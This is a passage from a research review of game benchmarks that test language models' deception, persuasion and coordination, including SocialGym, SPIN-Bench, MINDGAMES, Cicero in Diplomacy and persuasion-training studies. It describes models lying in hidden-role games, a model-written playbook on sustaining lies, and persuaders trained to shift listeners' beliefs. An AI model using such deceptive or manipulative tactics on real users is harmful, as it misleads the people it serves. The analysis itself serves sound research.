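The models rank in almost the same order on deception and persuasion. GPT-4o is second on one and fourth on the other, which shifts two other models by one place each. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/336, or 0.89. For deception and coordination, the squared differences add up to 32 and the correlation is 0.43.

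With ten models, the contrast is much starker. The rank correlation between deception and persuasion is about 0.96, while the correlation between deception and coordination is about −0.10. Two of the added models are good coordinators by this measure but poor persuaders. Gemma3-4B has the highest coordination rating (1051) and a persuasion rating of 930. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the tournament, is rated 1047 for coordination and 921 for persuasion.

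The correlation of −0.10 fits the separate-skills hypothesis but is too imprecise to confirm it. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.69 to 0.57, which includes both the 0.43 from the earlier tournament and a strong negative correlation. He et al. publish reliabilities for the five families but not for the skill labels, so we can't work out how much noise has weakened the correlation. The bigger problem is what the ratings measure.

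### What counts as coordination

Chicken, the Minority Game and Insider are the only rated games with the coordination label. The ten-model tournament's schedule implies 1,080 comparisons each for the Minority Game and Insider and 270 for Chicken, so Chicken supplies about a ninth of the coordination comparisons.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Both do badly if they crash, so they share an interest in avoiding it. But if only one swerves, the other gets more points and wins the comparison. If both swerve, they tie. The rating therefore rewards a model for making its partner give way, much as it rewards stubbornness in Battle of the Sexes.

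In the Minority Game, five players each pick one of two options, and those on the less popular side win the round. If four players choose at random, the fifth wins when at most one of them picks the same option as she does, which has a probability of 5/16 whichever option she picks. Random play is an equilibrium, and He and colleagues point out that no strategy beats it by much. A model can do better against predictable opponents, but it does so by exploiting their habits rather than helping them.

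Insider comes closest to testing teamwork, and it gives the strangest result. Five players look for a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. One of them, the Insider, already knows the word. Everyone loses if nobody finds it, so the Insider has to help the group without standing out. The others, called Citizens, then try to identify the Insider.

Qwen3-1.7B is last in the overall ranking but catches the Insider more often than any other model. Its Citizens ask such poor questions that only 16% get a yes, compared with 39 to 71% for the other models. The Insider therefore has to name the word, and is the only player to guess correctly in 80% of these games. One Citizen then accuses the Insider, and the others copy the accusation word for word. Qwen3-1.7B's Citizens catch the Insider in 76% of the games in which the group finds the word. GPT-5-mini's Citizens catch the Insider in only 26%,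 because they find the word together and a correct guess doesn't reveal who the Insider is.

GPT-5-mini's Citizens coordinate far better by the definition used here, since they find the word by building on one another's questions, but they score lower. This one unintended effect of the rules may account for much of Qwen3-1.7B's surprisingly high coordination rating.

If the three games measured a common skill, they should rank the models in a similar order. An anonymous draft of the paper, *Social Gym and SPARTAN* (2026), gives ratings for each game in the seven-model tournament. The rank correlation is 0.43 between Chicken and Insider, −0.14 between Chicken and the Minority Game, and −0.56 between the Minority Game and Insider. These figures are very noisy with only seven models, but they show no sign of a common skill. He et al. suggest, from the narrow spread of the coordination ratings,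 that current models are about equally mediocre at pure coordination. It seems more likely that the games measure different things and that pooling them averaged out the differences between models.

### Cooperative games with a winner

The four games that He and colleagues class as cooperative are the stag hunt, Battle of the Sexes, a public goods game and the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or pass. Win rates in these games count who outscored whom and ignore how well the group did, so they don't directly measure coordination skill, even though these games should be the natural place to look for it.

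In the public goods game described earlier, if three players contribute their 100 points and the fourth keeps its own, each contributor ends up with 150 and the free rider with 250. The free rider beats the other three, even though the group has 700 points instead of the 800 it could have had. In Battle of the Sexes, if two players take turns perfectly, they tie and neither gets a win.

Bargaining, one of the rated games, shows this effect in real models. In each of ten rounds, two players split 10 tokens, and if one rejects the other's offer, neither gets anything. When a player accepts 4 tokens, both get more than they would from a rejection, but the proposer gets 2 more than the other player. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. Across the ten models, those that accepted more low offers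 tended to win fewer games (a rank correlation of −0.57).

Dead Last includes a better test of coordination, although the game is labeled for negotiation, persuasion and theory of mind but not for coordination. Its three finalists share 100 points only if all three propose the same split, so they must agree on one of many possible splits. They did so in 40% of finals. Reporting that rate for each model, in finals with three copies of the same model or three different models, would measure coordination skill better than the coordination rating does.

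In Survivor and Dead Last, players often call on the others to vote together against a named player. After GPT-5-mini's first call against someone, 74% of the other players' votes went to that person, the highest share of any model. GPT-5-mini also stuck to its own calls most reliably, in 92% of cases. Gemma3-4B, which leads on the coordination label, did so in only 59%, the lowest figure of the ten. Sticking to a call is a crude measure, because a good ally sometimes has to drop its own plan and join another. He and colleagues found that strong models did this when support for their call faded, while weak ones voted for players nobody had named. Even so, GPT-5-mini, the most persuasive model, looks like a good coordinator in these games, while Gemma3-4B doesn't, despite having the best coordination rating.

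### What counts as deception

The deception and persuasion ratings, which correlate at 0.96, are based partly on the same games. Ten rated games have the deception label and five have the persuasion label, and three of these (Chameleon, Spyfall and Undercover) have both. Their wins and losses count towards both ratings, which would push the correlation up even if the skills were unrelated.

The deception rating also combines the results of liars with those of the honest players who try to catch them. In Undercover, for example, two of the six players receive a secret word similar to the one the others receive, such as "microscope" instead of "telescope", but nobody knows which group they are in. Everyone describes their word, and the players vote out whoever seems not to fit. The models' ratings range from 815 to 1521 when they play in the majority, but only from 781 to 995 when they play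 the odd ones out. Most of the differences between models in this deception game therefore come from catching the odd ones out.

In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants carry bags of goods past a sheriff. They can hide contraband in the bags and offer a bribe to avoid inspection. The two best players were Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma3-4B. As merchants, they smuggled contraband in 2% and 6% of their bags, respectively, and as sheriffs they inspected most of the bags that came with a bribe. SocialGym credits them with deception, although they did well by being honest merchants and suspicious sheriffs.

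In Undercover, GPT-5-mini sometimes deceived other players by using the same kind of inference that coordination requires. When it was one of the odd ones out, it sometimes worked out the majority's word from what the others had said and described that word instead of its own. In one game it held "microscope", heard someone mention an observatory, and said it would take its object there to study the sky. Players who blended in like this went out in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for those who kept describing their own word. A speaker in a reference game also has to work out what the others have in mind and choose words that fit it. This behavior fits the shared-core hypothesis, but because only GPT-5-mini did it, we can't tell whether the ability varies separately from general capability.

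### Honest teams and concealed teams

Ratings for each side of the hidden-role games avoid the problem of mixed labels. In Resistance, three honest players and two Spies go through up to five missions. A leader proposes a team, everyone votes on it, and any Spy on the team can secretly sabotage the mission. These are the ratings of two models with opposite profiles:

| Model | Honest side | Spies |
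|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1296 | 1076 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 603 | 1050 |

Random players win equally often on both sides, so these gaps come from the models. But they aren't a double dissociation, because GPT-5-mini leads on both sides. Qwen2.5-3B is nearly level as a Spy but does very poorly as an honest player.

Qwen2.5-3B does badly as an honest player because it rejects nearly every team. It approved 22% of the teams with a Spy and only 7% of the teams without one, while GPT-5-mini approved 73% of the teams with a Spy and 96% of those without. Under the game's published rules, the Spies win if the players reject five teams in a row, so they can beat an honest side that rejects nearly everything without having to lie. When Qwen2.5-3B filled every seat, the Spies won all 60 games. Its honest players failed to coordinate, but the deception rating counts this as a weakness in a deception game.

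Across the six hidden-role games, the gap between the sides exceeds 100 Elo in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game. Many of these gaps partly reflect the rules. For example, all ten models do better as the Chameleon, the one player who doesn't know a secret word, but random play already gives that side an advantage of 200 Elo. The honest players, called Citizens, also help the Chameleon by revealing the word. Even in games where nobody gave it away as a clue, GPT-4o's Citizens said it during the discussion 96% of the time and GPT-5-mini's did so 68% of the time. The Chameleon can use this to guess the word, so part of its success comes from its opponents' mistakes.

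Which side looks stronger also depends on the opponents. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models and 37% against copies of itself. It presumably lied no worse to its copies, which were harder to fool.

### General capability and theory of mind

He and colleagues compared the ratings with tests from outside the suite. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult exam questions on many subjects and is a rough measure of general capability. ToMBench asks questions about what characters in short stories believe, want or feel:

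| Model | Hidden-role Elo | Normal-form Elo | MMLU-Pro (%) | ToMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1139 | 1123 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1116 | 1020 | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1046 | 993 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1054 | 1000 | 66.9 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1026 | 1029 | 72.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1038 | 890 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 904 | 1055 | 41.7 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 917 | 994 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
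| Qwen2.5-3B | 902 | 919 | 44.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 858 | 976 | 41.1 | 49.7 |

The rank correlations calculated from these scores are higher for the hidden-role ratings (0.81 with MMLU-Pro and 0.90 with ToMBench) than for the normal-form ratings (0.56 and 0.38). Much of this difference comes from Gemma3-4B, which ranks second on the normal-form games but second from last on ToMBench.

The two outside tests also correlate with each other (0.83), so general capability could explain the link between theory of mind and success in hidden-role games. After adjusting for MMLU-Pro, a partial correlation of about 0.71 remains, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. The adjustment probably removes too little, because MMLU-Pro is an imperfect measure of capability. The result is still some evidence that theory of mind helps with hidden-role games beyond general knowledge. The low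 correlation for the normal-form games doesn't show that coordination needs less theory of mind, because most models hardly beat random play in those games.

Formatting errors could also explain part of the gap between strong and weak models. The game software could not use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's moves as written, compared with 11.1% of Qwen3-1.7B's, and such errors count against the model. Most of them occurred in Bohnanza, a card-trading game. Without Bohnanza, the highest error rate is 5.9%, so formatting is a minor confound in the hidden-role games.

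### Taking away the discussion

To measure how much the outcome depends on what players say, He and colleagues replayed four games with the same seats, roles and starting conditions but no discussion. In Werewolf, the werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%, so on balance discussion had helped the villagers more than the werewolves.

GPT-5-mini's win rate as the villagers fell the most, from 96% with discussion to 30% without. One villager, the Seer, learns other players' roles at night but can't share them without discussion. The Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy dropped from 53% to 40%, about what they would get by voting at random.

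A model that skips the discussion also loses a chance to think before it votes, so He et al. ran a third version in which each player wrote its reasoning privately instead of speaking. GPT-5-mini's villagers won just 22% of these games, so hearing from the other players is what matters.

The models' ratings in Werewolf spanned 725 points with discussion and 232 without, though their ranking hardly changed. Most of the difference between strong and weak models in this game therefore comes from how they use conversation. In Dead Last, the share of finals that ended in an agreed split fell from 40% to 2% without discussion.

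These results don't separate the two skills, because removing the discussion silences both the Seer and the werewolves. As in Mini-Mafia, silencing only the liars would be more revealing. The drop in Dead Last is easier to interpret. Its finalists all know they need to agree, but without talking they can't single out one split, just as strangers can't agree on one of nine identical levers.

### Advice that helps one side

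He and colleagues also tried to improve the models' play with written advice, a method they call SPARTAN. A model plays ten games against copies of itself, then reads the full records, including moves hidden during play, and writes a playbook of 1,000 to 1,500 words on deception, detection, persuasion, sharing information, alliances and timing. Every player on one side then gets the playbook at the start of its prompt, while the other side is the same model without it.

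The table gives the change in Elo compared with no advice. An asterisk means that the 95% confidence interval excludes zero:

| Advice | GPT-5-mini, honest side | GPT-5-mini, concealed side | Qwen3-32B, honest side | Qwen3-32B, concealed side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playbook from the same game | +26 | +76* | +53 | −10 |
| Playbook pooled from several games | −97* | +47 | −82* | +40 |
| Playbook pooled from the other games only | −64 | +39 | −117* | +27 |
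| General game advice, written without playing | −41 | +7 | +51 | −86* |
| Advice on everyday social life | +7 | +6 | −91* | +56 |

The pooled playbook hurt both models on the honest side and may have helped them a little on the concealed side. An improvement in general social skill should have helped on both sides. The two effects differ by 144 points for GPT-5-mini and 122 for Qwen, and neither difference is likely to be chance if the errors on the two sides are independent.

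The playbooks' content may explain why they hurt the honest side. An excerpt from one that GPT-5-mini wrote for Werewolf recommends building a consistent persona before lying and avoiding claims to an important role. A villager who follows this advice may withhold information the team needs. But advice on everyday life, with no game tactics, hurt Qwen's honest side just as much, so any long and irrelevant text might have the same effect on Qwen. The everyday advice didn't affect GPT-5-mini, so for that model the content of the pooled playbook is the more likely cause.

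None of these tests included a game in which everyone shares a payoff, so we can't tell from them whether learning to lie makes a model better or worse at coordination. In an experiment with the earlier version of the suite, Qwen3-32B's win rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 13% to 58% with its own playbook, by far its clearest improvement. But a player wins that game by defecting while its partner cooperates, so the higher win rate, which the suite recorded as better social play, most likely reflected a weaker disposition to cooperate.

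The most extreme result came from bad advice. He et al. had GPT-5-mini write a strategy for Resistance from the rules alone, then criticise and revise it twice. Under the final strategy, both Spies were supposed to sabotage every mission they were on together. One sabotage is normally enough to make a mission fail, and two reveal to everyone that the team contained two Spies. Both Spies sabotaged the same mission 38 times, compared with 15 without the advice, and they won 1 of 60 games instead of about 20. They would have needed a convention for which of them sabotages, which is the same kind of problem Ana and Ben face when picking a meeting place without a phone.

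## SPIN-Bench and MINDGAMES: cooperative and deceptive games in one test suite

SocialGym's coordination ratings come from games with winners, so a model can score well by beating its partner. Two other projects include both a cooperative game and a deceptive one. In SPIN-Bench, a test suite from 2025, language models play Hanabi, where everyone shares one score, and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2025 that included Codenames, where partners communicate through one-word clues, and the deception game Secret Mafia.

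### Promises that nobody can enforce

In Diplomacy, seven players control the powers of Europe just before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, which let their owners maintain armies and fleets, and a player wins by holding 18. Before each move, the players talk in public or in private and can promise whatever they like. Then they all write secret orders, which take effect at the same time.

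Alliances matter because equally strong units block each other. If Germany and Russia both order a fleet into Sweden, neither gets in. But if England orders its fleet in Norway to support Germany's, Germany takes Sweden. Germany has to persuade England to help, and England has to judge whether Germany will keep its word or attack Norway instead.

Diplomacy became prominent in AI research in 2022, when Meta introduced Cicero, a program that picks its moves with a strategic model and uses a language model to write messages that match them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Press reports credited it with a talent for negotiation and trickery.

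Wongkamjan and colleagues tested that claim in 24 new games, in which Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and people filled the rest. It won 20 games, compared with the 14 or so it would have won if every seat had an equal chance. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded what each player planned to do before any talking began. A suggestion counted as persuasive only if the recipient carried it out without having already planned to. Cicero and the human players each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, with these results:

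| Persuader | Listener | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

Cicero won most of the games but persuaded people about half as often as human players did. Distrust may explain part of the gap in persuasion. The participants knew that bots were playing and became good at spotting them. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from human players.

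Yet Cicero seems to have broken its word less often than people did. Software that compared messages with moves found broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of messages between people, although about half of the flagged messages were false alarms. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero is less deceptive than people. This describes its tendency to deceive rather than its ability, because a program that writes its messages to match its planned moves will rarely break a promise, however well it could lie.

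Another experiment tested whether Cicero needed to talk. In 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained them only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages from old games (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. At least against its own copies, Cicero did well because of its tactics, so a high rank in Diplomacy is not evidence of persuasive skill.

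### Five models in Hanabi and Diplomacy

The updated SPIN-Bench rankings list Hanabi scores for 11 models but no Diplomacy scores. The models added later include o4-mini, which averaged 12.4 points out of 25 in Hanabi, and Llama 4 Maverick, which averaged 4.3. In the original tests, six models played Diplomacy against one another, and five of them also played Hanabi. In the main Diplomacy set-up, the tested model played Russia, and three other models shared the remaining six powers.

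| Model | Hanabi score, averaged over team sizes | Supply centres without negotiation | Supply centres with negotiation | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 15.1 | 17 | 10 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 16 | 16 | 42% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5.5 | 7 | 8 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 5.2 | 15 | 17 | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.0 | 0 | 5 | 41% |

The rank correlation between models' Hanabi and Diplomacy results is 0.9 when Diplomacy is played without negotiation and 0.3 when it is played with negotiation. We would expect this drop if negotiation required a separate skill, but there is far too little data to show that it does. Random rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.3 or more about a third of the time, and each Diplomacy result seems to come from a single game. The correlation also depends on which Hanabi scores are used. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6 points in two-player games and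 16 in three-player games, and using only the two-player scores raises the correlation with negotiation from 0.3 to 0.7.

General capability could explain the correlation of 0.9. The five models ranked in the same order in Diplomacy without negotiation as on the suite's planning puzzles, which involve no other players. In another Diplomacy test, ten models each played France against six powers that never moved, and only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o won within 20 game years. A model that can't conquer passive neighbours will probably do badly against active ones, even if it is persuasive.

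The share of proposals accepted comes closer to measuring persuasion. In a separate game in which all six models competed, this share had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the Hanabi scores. Random shuffling would produce a correlation at least that high about once in 15 times. But a proposal counted as accepted if the recipient agreed or didn't object, even if the recipient would have done the same thing anyway. o1 sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, and almost all its proposals benefited both sides. Finding such deals is closer to coordination than to adversarial persuasion, so a link with Hanabi wouldn't be surprising. The measure that Wongkamjan and colleagues used on Cicero would be a better test because it requires a change of plan.

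### When talking made play worse

The researchers also tested three of the models in line-ups of two, three, four and five models. These are the supply centres each model held at the end, added up over the four line-ups:

| Model | Without negotiation | With negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 29 | 37 |

o1 did worse with negotiation in every line-up. The researchers suggest that intense social interaction disrupts its planning, but o1's orders fit another explanation at least as well. With negotiation, its attacks fell from 141 to 45, a steeper drop than in its moves overall (451 to 267), and 85% of its moves succeeded instead of 75%. A confused player would more likely have issued orders that failed. o1 may simply have kept the peace it kept proposing while its rivals expanded. If so, negotiation revealed a peaceful disposition rather than a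 lack of skill. The order counts can't settle this, because a player that loses supply centres also has fewer units to attack with.

Negotiation led to very little military cooperation. In the games with negotiation, o1 ordered its units to support one another 166 times but another player's units only four times. So these models' Diplomacy results are weak evidence of how well they build alliances.

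### Two tracks with different agents

The MINDGAMES competition was much larger. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games in a practice stage and a final stage. The four games handled invalid moves differently:

| Game | Final-stage games | Games with a recorded error | Consequence of invalid moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1,491 | 8.5% | Two in a row lose the game |
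| Prisoner's dilemma | 1,012 | 0% | The software enters "cooperate" |
| Codenames | 879 | 38.6% | An illegal clue loses the game |
| Secret Mafia | 882 | 50.3% | Two invalid votes in a row remove the player |

Codenames is the best test of coordination among them. Two teams of two compete on a board of 25 words. On each team, the spymaster knows which words belong to the team and gives a one-word clue and a number, such as "metal 3". The partner then guesses which words the spymaster means. As in Hanabi, both players have to work out what a short hint will mean to the other.

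The organisers put Secret Mafia in a Social Deduction Track and the other three games in a Generalization Track. Each track had one division for open-weight models with up to about 9 billion parameters and another without a size limit. A high rank in the Generalization Track doesn't establish that an agent is good at coordinating. Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops between battlefields, involves no partner and no conversation. In the prisoner's dilemma, which had three players and a chat before each decision, only the highest scorers won, so an agent could win by exploiting those that cooperated.

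### Winning by making fewer mistakes

Secret Mafia begins with two mafia members and four honest players, and the mafia wins once the two sides are equal in number. Suppose the mafia kills an honest player on the first night, leaving two against three. If another honest player then casts two invalid votes in a row, the software removes that player, and the mafia wins at two against two without having deceived anyone.

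The leading agents in the small-model division benefited from many such mistakes. RLGaming's agent, which came first, made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one other player made an error in 129 of them. Odyssean's agent, which came third, made no errors in its 106 games, while at least one other player made an error in 105 of them. A few agents made many of the errors, including one from the team Order of the Phoenix that made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

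Many of the errors were harmless, because the software silently corrected invalid moves by the doctor or the detective. But 61 of RLGaming's games included a forfeit by another player. The leading agents' games that ended early lasted under three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, which left little time to build up a lie or expose one. Wang and colleagues therefore think the Secret Mafia ranking mainly measures how robust an agent is to other agents' failures.

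### Did any agent play both games?

The published final-stage rankings for Codenames and Secret Mafia have no agent names in common. Three teams appear in both rankings in the small-model division, but each used different agents for the two games. RLGaming, for example, built its Codenames agent on Llama 3.1 8B and its Secret Mafia agent on Qwen3-8B. Comparing a team's two ranks therefore means comparing two programs, and perhaps how much work the team put into each.

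The released data include an agent name for every player in every game, so researchers can search for names that appear in both. The most likely matches are agents from the practice stage and the baseline agents the organisers supplied to keep games running.

A new experiment would be better, and Wang and colleagues have published most of what it needs. They provide a fixed set of opponents and a schedule of 36 Codenames games and 96 Secret Mafia games for each new agent. The two games are in separate tracks, but the same agent could play both. To compare coordination with deception, the experiment would also have to report each agent's results as a mafia member separately. An agent has that role in about 32 of its 96 games, which gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Telling the three hypotheses apart would require many more games and several dozen models.

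### A dissociation made of illegal clues

Two of the teams that entered both tracks show how errors can create a dissociation. In the small-model division, Corleone did better than Odyssean in Codenames and worse in Secret Mafia:

| Result | Corleone | Odyssean |
|---|---|---|
| Secret Mafia games won | 32.9% | 46.2% |
| Codenames games won | 51.1% | 40.9% |
| Codenames games lost through its own illegal clue | 4 of 45 | 12 of 44 |
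| Estimated wins in Codenames games without illegal clues | 47% | 46% |

Corleone's lead in Codenames seems to come almost entirely from giving fewer illegal clues, so the first two rows would be weak evidence of a double dissociation even if each team had used the same agent in both games. The last row is an estimate from the published counts, which add up to 74 games among the five small-model agents, 43 of them cut short by an illegal clue. It assumes that when another player gave the illegal clue, it was the agent's teammate one time in three, since each agent had one teammate and two opponents. With only 22 and 16 games left, the estimates are very rough.

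An illegal clue lets a partner down, so anyone choosing an AI teammate should care about it. But the spymaster has usually just used a word from the board, which is little evidence of how well it understands its partner.

Errors can also make two separate skills look like one. Suppose model A wins 60% of its coordination games and 40% of its deception games, while model B, when it makes no invalid moves, wins 40% of its coordination games and 60% of its deception games. If invalid moves make B forfeit half its games of each kind, its win rates drop to 20% and 30%. A then leads on both tests, even though B is better at deception when its moves are valid.

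The way the software handles errors can affect results as much as the number of errors. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that garbled every decision would have looked perfectly cooperative. In Colonel Blotto, Odyssean's small-model agent forfeited 77 of 79 games because of invalid moves, so we can infer almost nothing about its strategy from its last place there.

Counting only error-free games is not a good solution, because the top five small-model agents in Secret Mafia each had just one, and such games are more likely to involve careful opponents. It would be better to give every agent a list of legal moves, let it retry after a mistake, and report its error rate separately from its win rate.

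## Training one skill and testing the other

Training one skill and testing the other gives more direct evidence than comparing different models, but only if a control copy of the model gets the same amount of training on an unrelated task.

Suppose a model wins 40% of its persuasion games. After training on Hanabi, one copy wins 50%, while another copy trained equally long on sudoku wins 47%. Seven of the Hanabi copy's ten extra points must come from something that both kinds of training improve, such as careful reasoning or answering in the right format. Only the other three are evidence that coordination and persuasion share something specific. Without the sudoku copy for comparison, all ten would look like evidence of a shared skill.

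### Children who learned to lie

*Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment of this kind with three-year-olds. The researchers first used a hiding game to find children who didn't lie. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where the candy was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to. The child needed ten candies to win a sticker, which meant pointing to the wrong cup every time.

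The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes six training sessions for 42 children who had told the truth in all ten rounds. One group learned about other people's minds. For example, they found out that a pencil box didn't contain pencils and had to work out what someone who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. The control group did tasks about quantities. Afterwards, the first group did better on theory-of-mind tests and lied more than the control group, and the difference in lying lasted for a month. Both groups had the same number of sessions, so extra practice with the experimenters can't explain the difference.

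This is good evidence that theory of mind helps children deceive, but it doesn't connect deception with coordination. The children were taught to reason about beliefs and then tested on lying, and neither task involved working with a partner. The lie was also very easy, since the experimenter always believed it, so the test shows whether a child lies but little about how well. Some of the children may have been able to lie from the start but preferred to be honest, though it's hard to see why a lesson about a pencil box would change that preference.

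It is also unclear which part of theory of mind matters. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Understanding that people want different things, and that they don't know what they haven't seen, predicted how the children's lying developed. Understanding false beliefs, which the pencil box teaches, did not. The ability to hold back an impulse also predicted lying, so even in children, some of the abilities that support deception aren't specifically social.

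### Hanabi training and a guessing game

Ramesh and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small model that doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers, to coordinate in Hanabi. Training it to copy the moves of o3 and Grok-3-mini raised its score by only about 21%. Reinforcement learning worked far better. The model chose moves in about 6,000 positions from o3's games and earned rewards based on another language model's ratings of the possible moves. Its average score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3 points out of 25 when the software listed the possible cards, and from about 1.7 to 8.3 when the model had to keep its own notes.

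The researchers then tried the trained model on other tasks:

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first run | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| Group guessing game, second run | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| Questions about events in long texts (shortest texts) | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Questions about events in long texts (longest texts) | 37.2 | 43.6 |
| Following instructions | 30.9 | 31.5 |
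| Competition mathematics | 48.7 | 50.0 |

In the guessing game, ten copies of the model each name a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target within 50 rounds. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

Suppose the target is 47 and all ten copies guess 4, for a sum of 40. If they all add 1, the sum jumps to 50. To reach 47, they must change their guesses by different amounts without talking. For instance, seven could add 1 while three stay at 4. The game therefore tests coordination. With 200 games in each run, a gain of 11 or 12 points is unlikely to be chance.

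The gain may still have little to do with understanding partners. A player that remembers its earlier guesses and the feedback on them will also do better, and the trained model was clearly better at keeping track of events in the longest texts. The nearly flat scores for mathematics and following instructions make a broad improvement in capability less likely, but they don't rule out better tracking. Ramesh and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original. Training another copy on a solo card game with the same kind of notes would have shown how much of the gain depended on the game being cooperative.

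They didn't test persuasion or deception, but they have released the trained model, so anyone could now run the same persuasion test on it and the original model. The models that Hua and colleagues trained to form conventions would also suit such a test.

### Persuaders that practise on other models

Cheng and You (2025) train persuasion directly in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They build on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how a speaker can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal.

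Suppose a court believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. If the prosecutor reveals the whole truth, the court convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor could instead order a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, which is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of all defendants. Half of these are guilty, so the court convicts everyone the test incriminates, twice as many people as before, even though it knows exactly how the test works.

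Choosing such a test and choosing a hint in Hanabi both require predicting what someone will conclude from partial information, which is one reason training either skill might improve the other.

Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, on about 2,700 examples drawn from debates and arguments. Another model played the listener and rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 7. The persuader's reward was larger the further this rating moved toward the persuader's position. A persuader could get this reward without choosing information cleverly if the listener believed its confident assertions.

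To find out whether the persuader had merely learned the weaknesses of one listener, the researchers tested it on two others. The table shows the average change in the listener's rating after three rounds of conversation, with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, for comparison:

| Listener | Before training | After training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
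| Mistral-7B (new) | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (new) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

The persuader improved more with Mistral than with the listener it had practised on, but hardly at all with Qwen. So it learned something that works on at least one other listener. But Mistral is easy to persuade, since even the untrained persuader moved it by 1.34 points. Cheng and You tested the trained persuader only on models, not people, and didn't test coordination. They also compared it only with the untrained model, so general improvements could explain part of the gain.

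*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by varying the listeners during training. The persuader acts as the prosecution and the listener as the court in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Some listeners follow Bayes' rule, while others have human biases. For example, a cautious listener that starts with a belief of 0.3 might move only halfway to the 0.7 that Bayes' rule gives, stopping at 0.5.

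Persuaders trained on a mixture of listeners changed beliefs 2.5 to 12% more than those trained only on Bayesian listeners, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Practice with varied partners is also a natural way to prepare for ad hoc teamwork, so the two skills may benefit from similar training. But that wouldn't make them the same skill, and a persuader may not need to adapt to its listener if its argument works on many types. Both groups trained on persuasion, so the comparison can't show how much persuasion training helps overall or how it affects coordination.

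Cheng and colleagues also came close to repeating Ding and colleagues' experiment with the children. They trained the same three small models to play listeners, rewarding them for changing their beliefs according to a given formula. This reduced the models' errors by 26.5% on formulas with settings outside the range used in training, so the models had learned something about how different people change their minds. But the researchers trained their persuaders separately and did not test whether the listeners had also become better at persuading.

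### Better liars or fewer invalid moves?

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to providing the missing control. It trained models through self-play on three two-player games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and a resource-trading game. Good trades can benefit both players, but SPIRAL rewards only winning, so even the trading game is zero-sum. The study did not include a cooperative game in training or testing.

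One of the games they kept for testing was Truth and Deception. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and has to find the true one. The table shows how often different versions of Qwen3-4B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at this game and at Pig Dice, a simple game of chance:

| Training | Truth and Deception (%) | Pig Dice (%) |
|---|---|---|
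| Base model, no game training | 49.6 | 0.2 |
| Instruction-tuned model, no game training | 75.5 | 97.6 |
| Base model, tic-tac-toe only | 79.9 | 97.6 |
| Base model, poker only | 81.6 | 98.8 |
| Base model, trading only | 82.8 | 98.6 |
| Base model, all three games | 84.0 | 99.8 |

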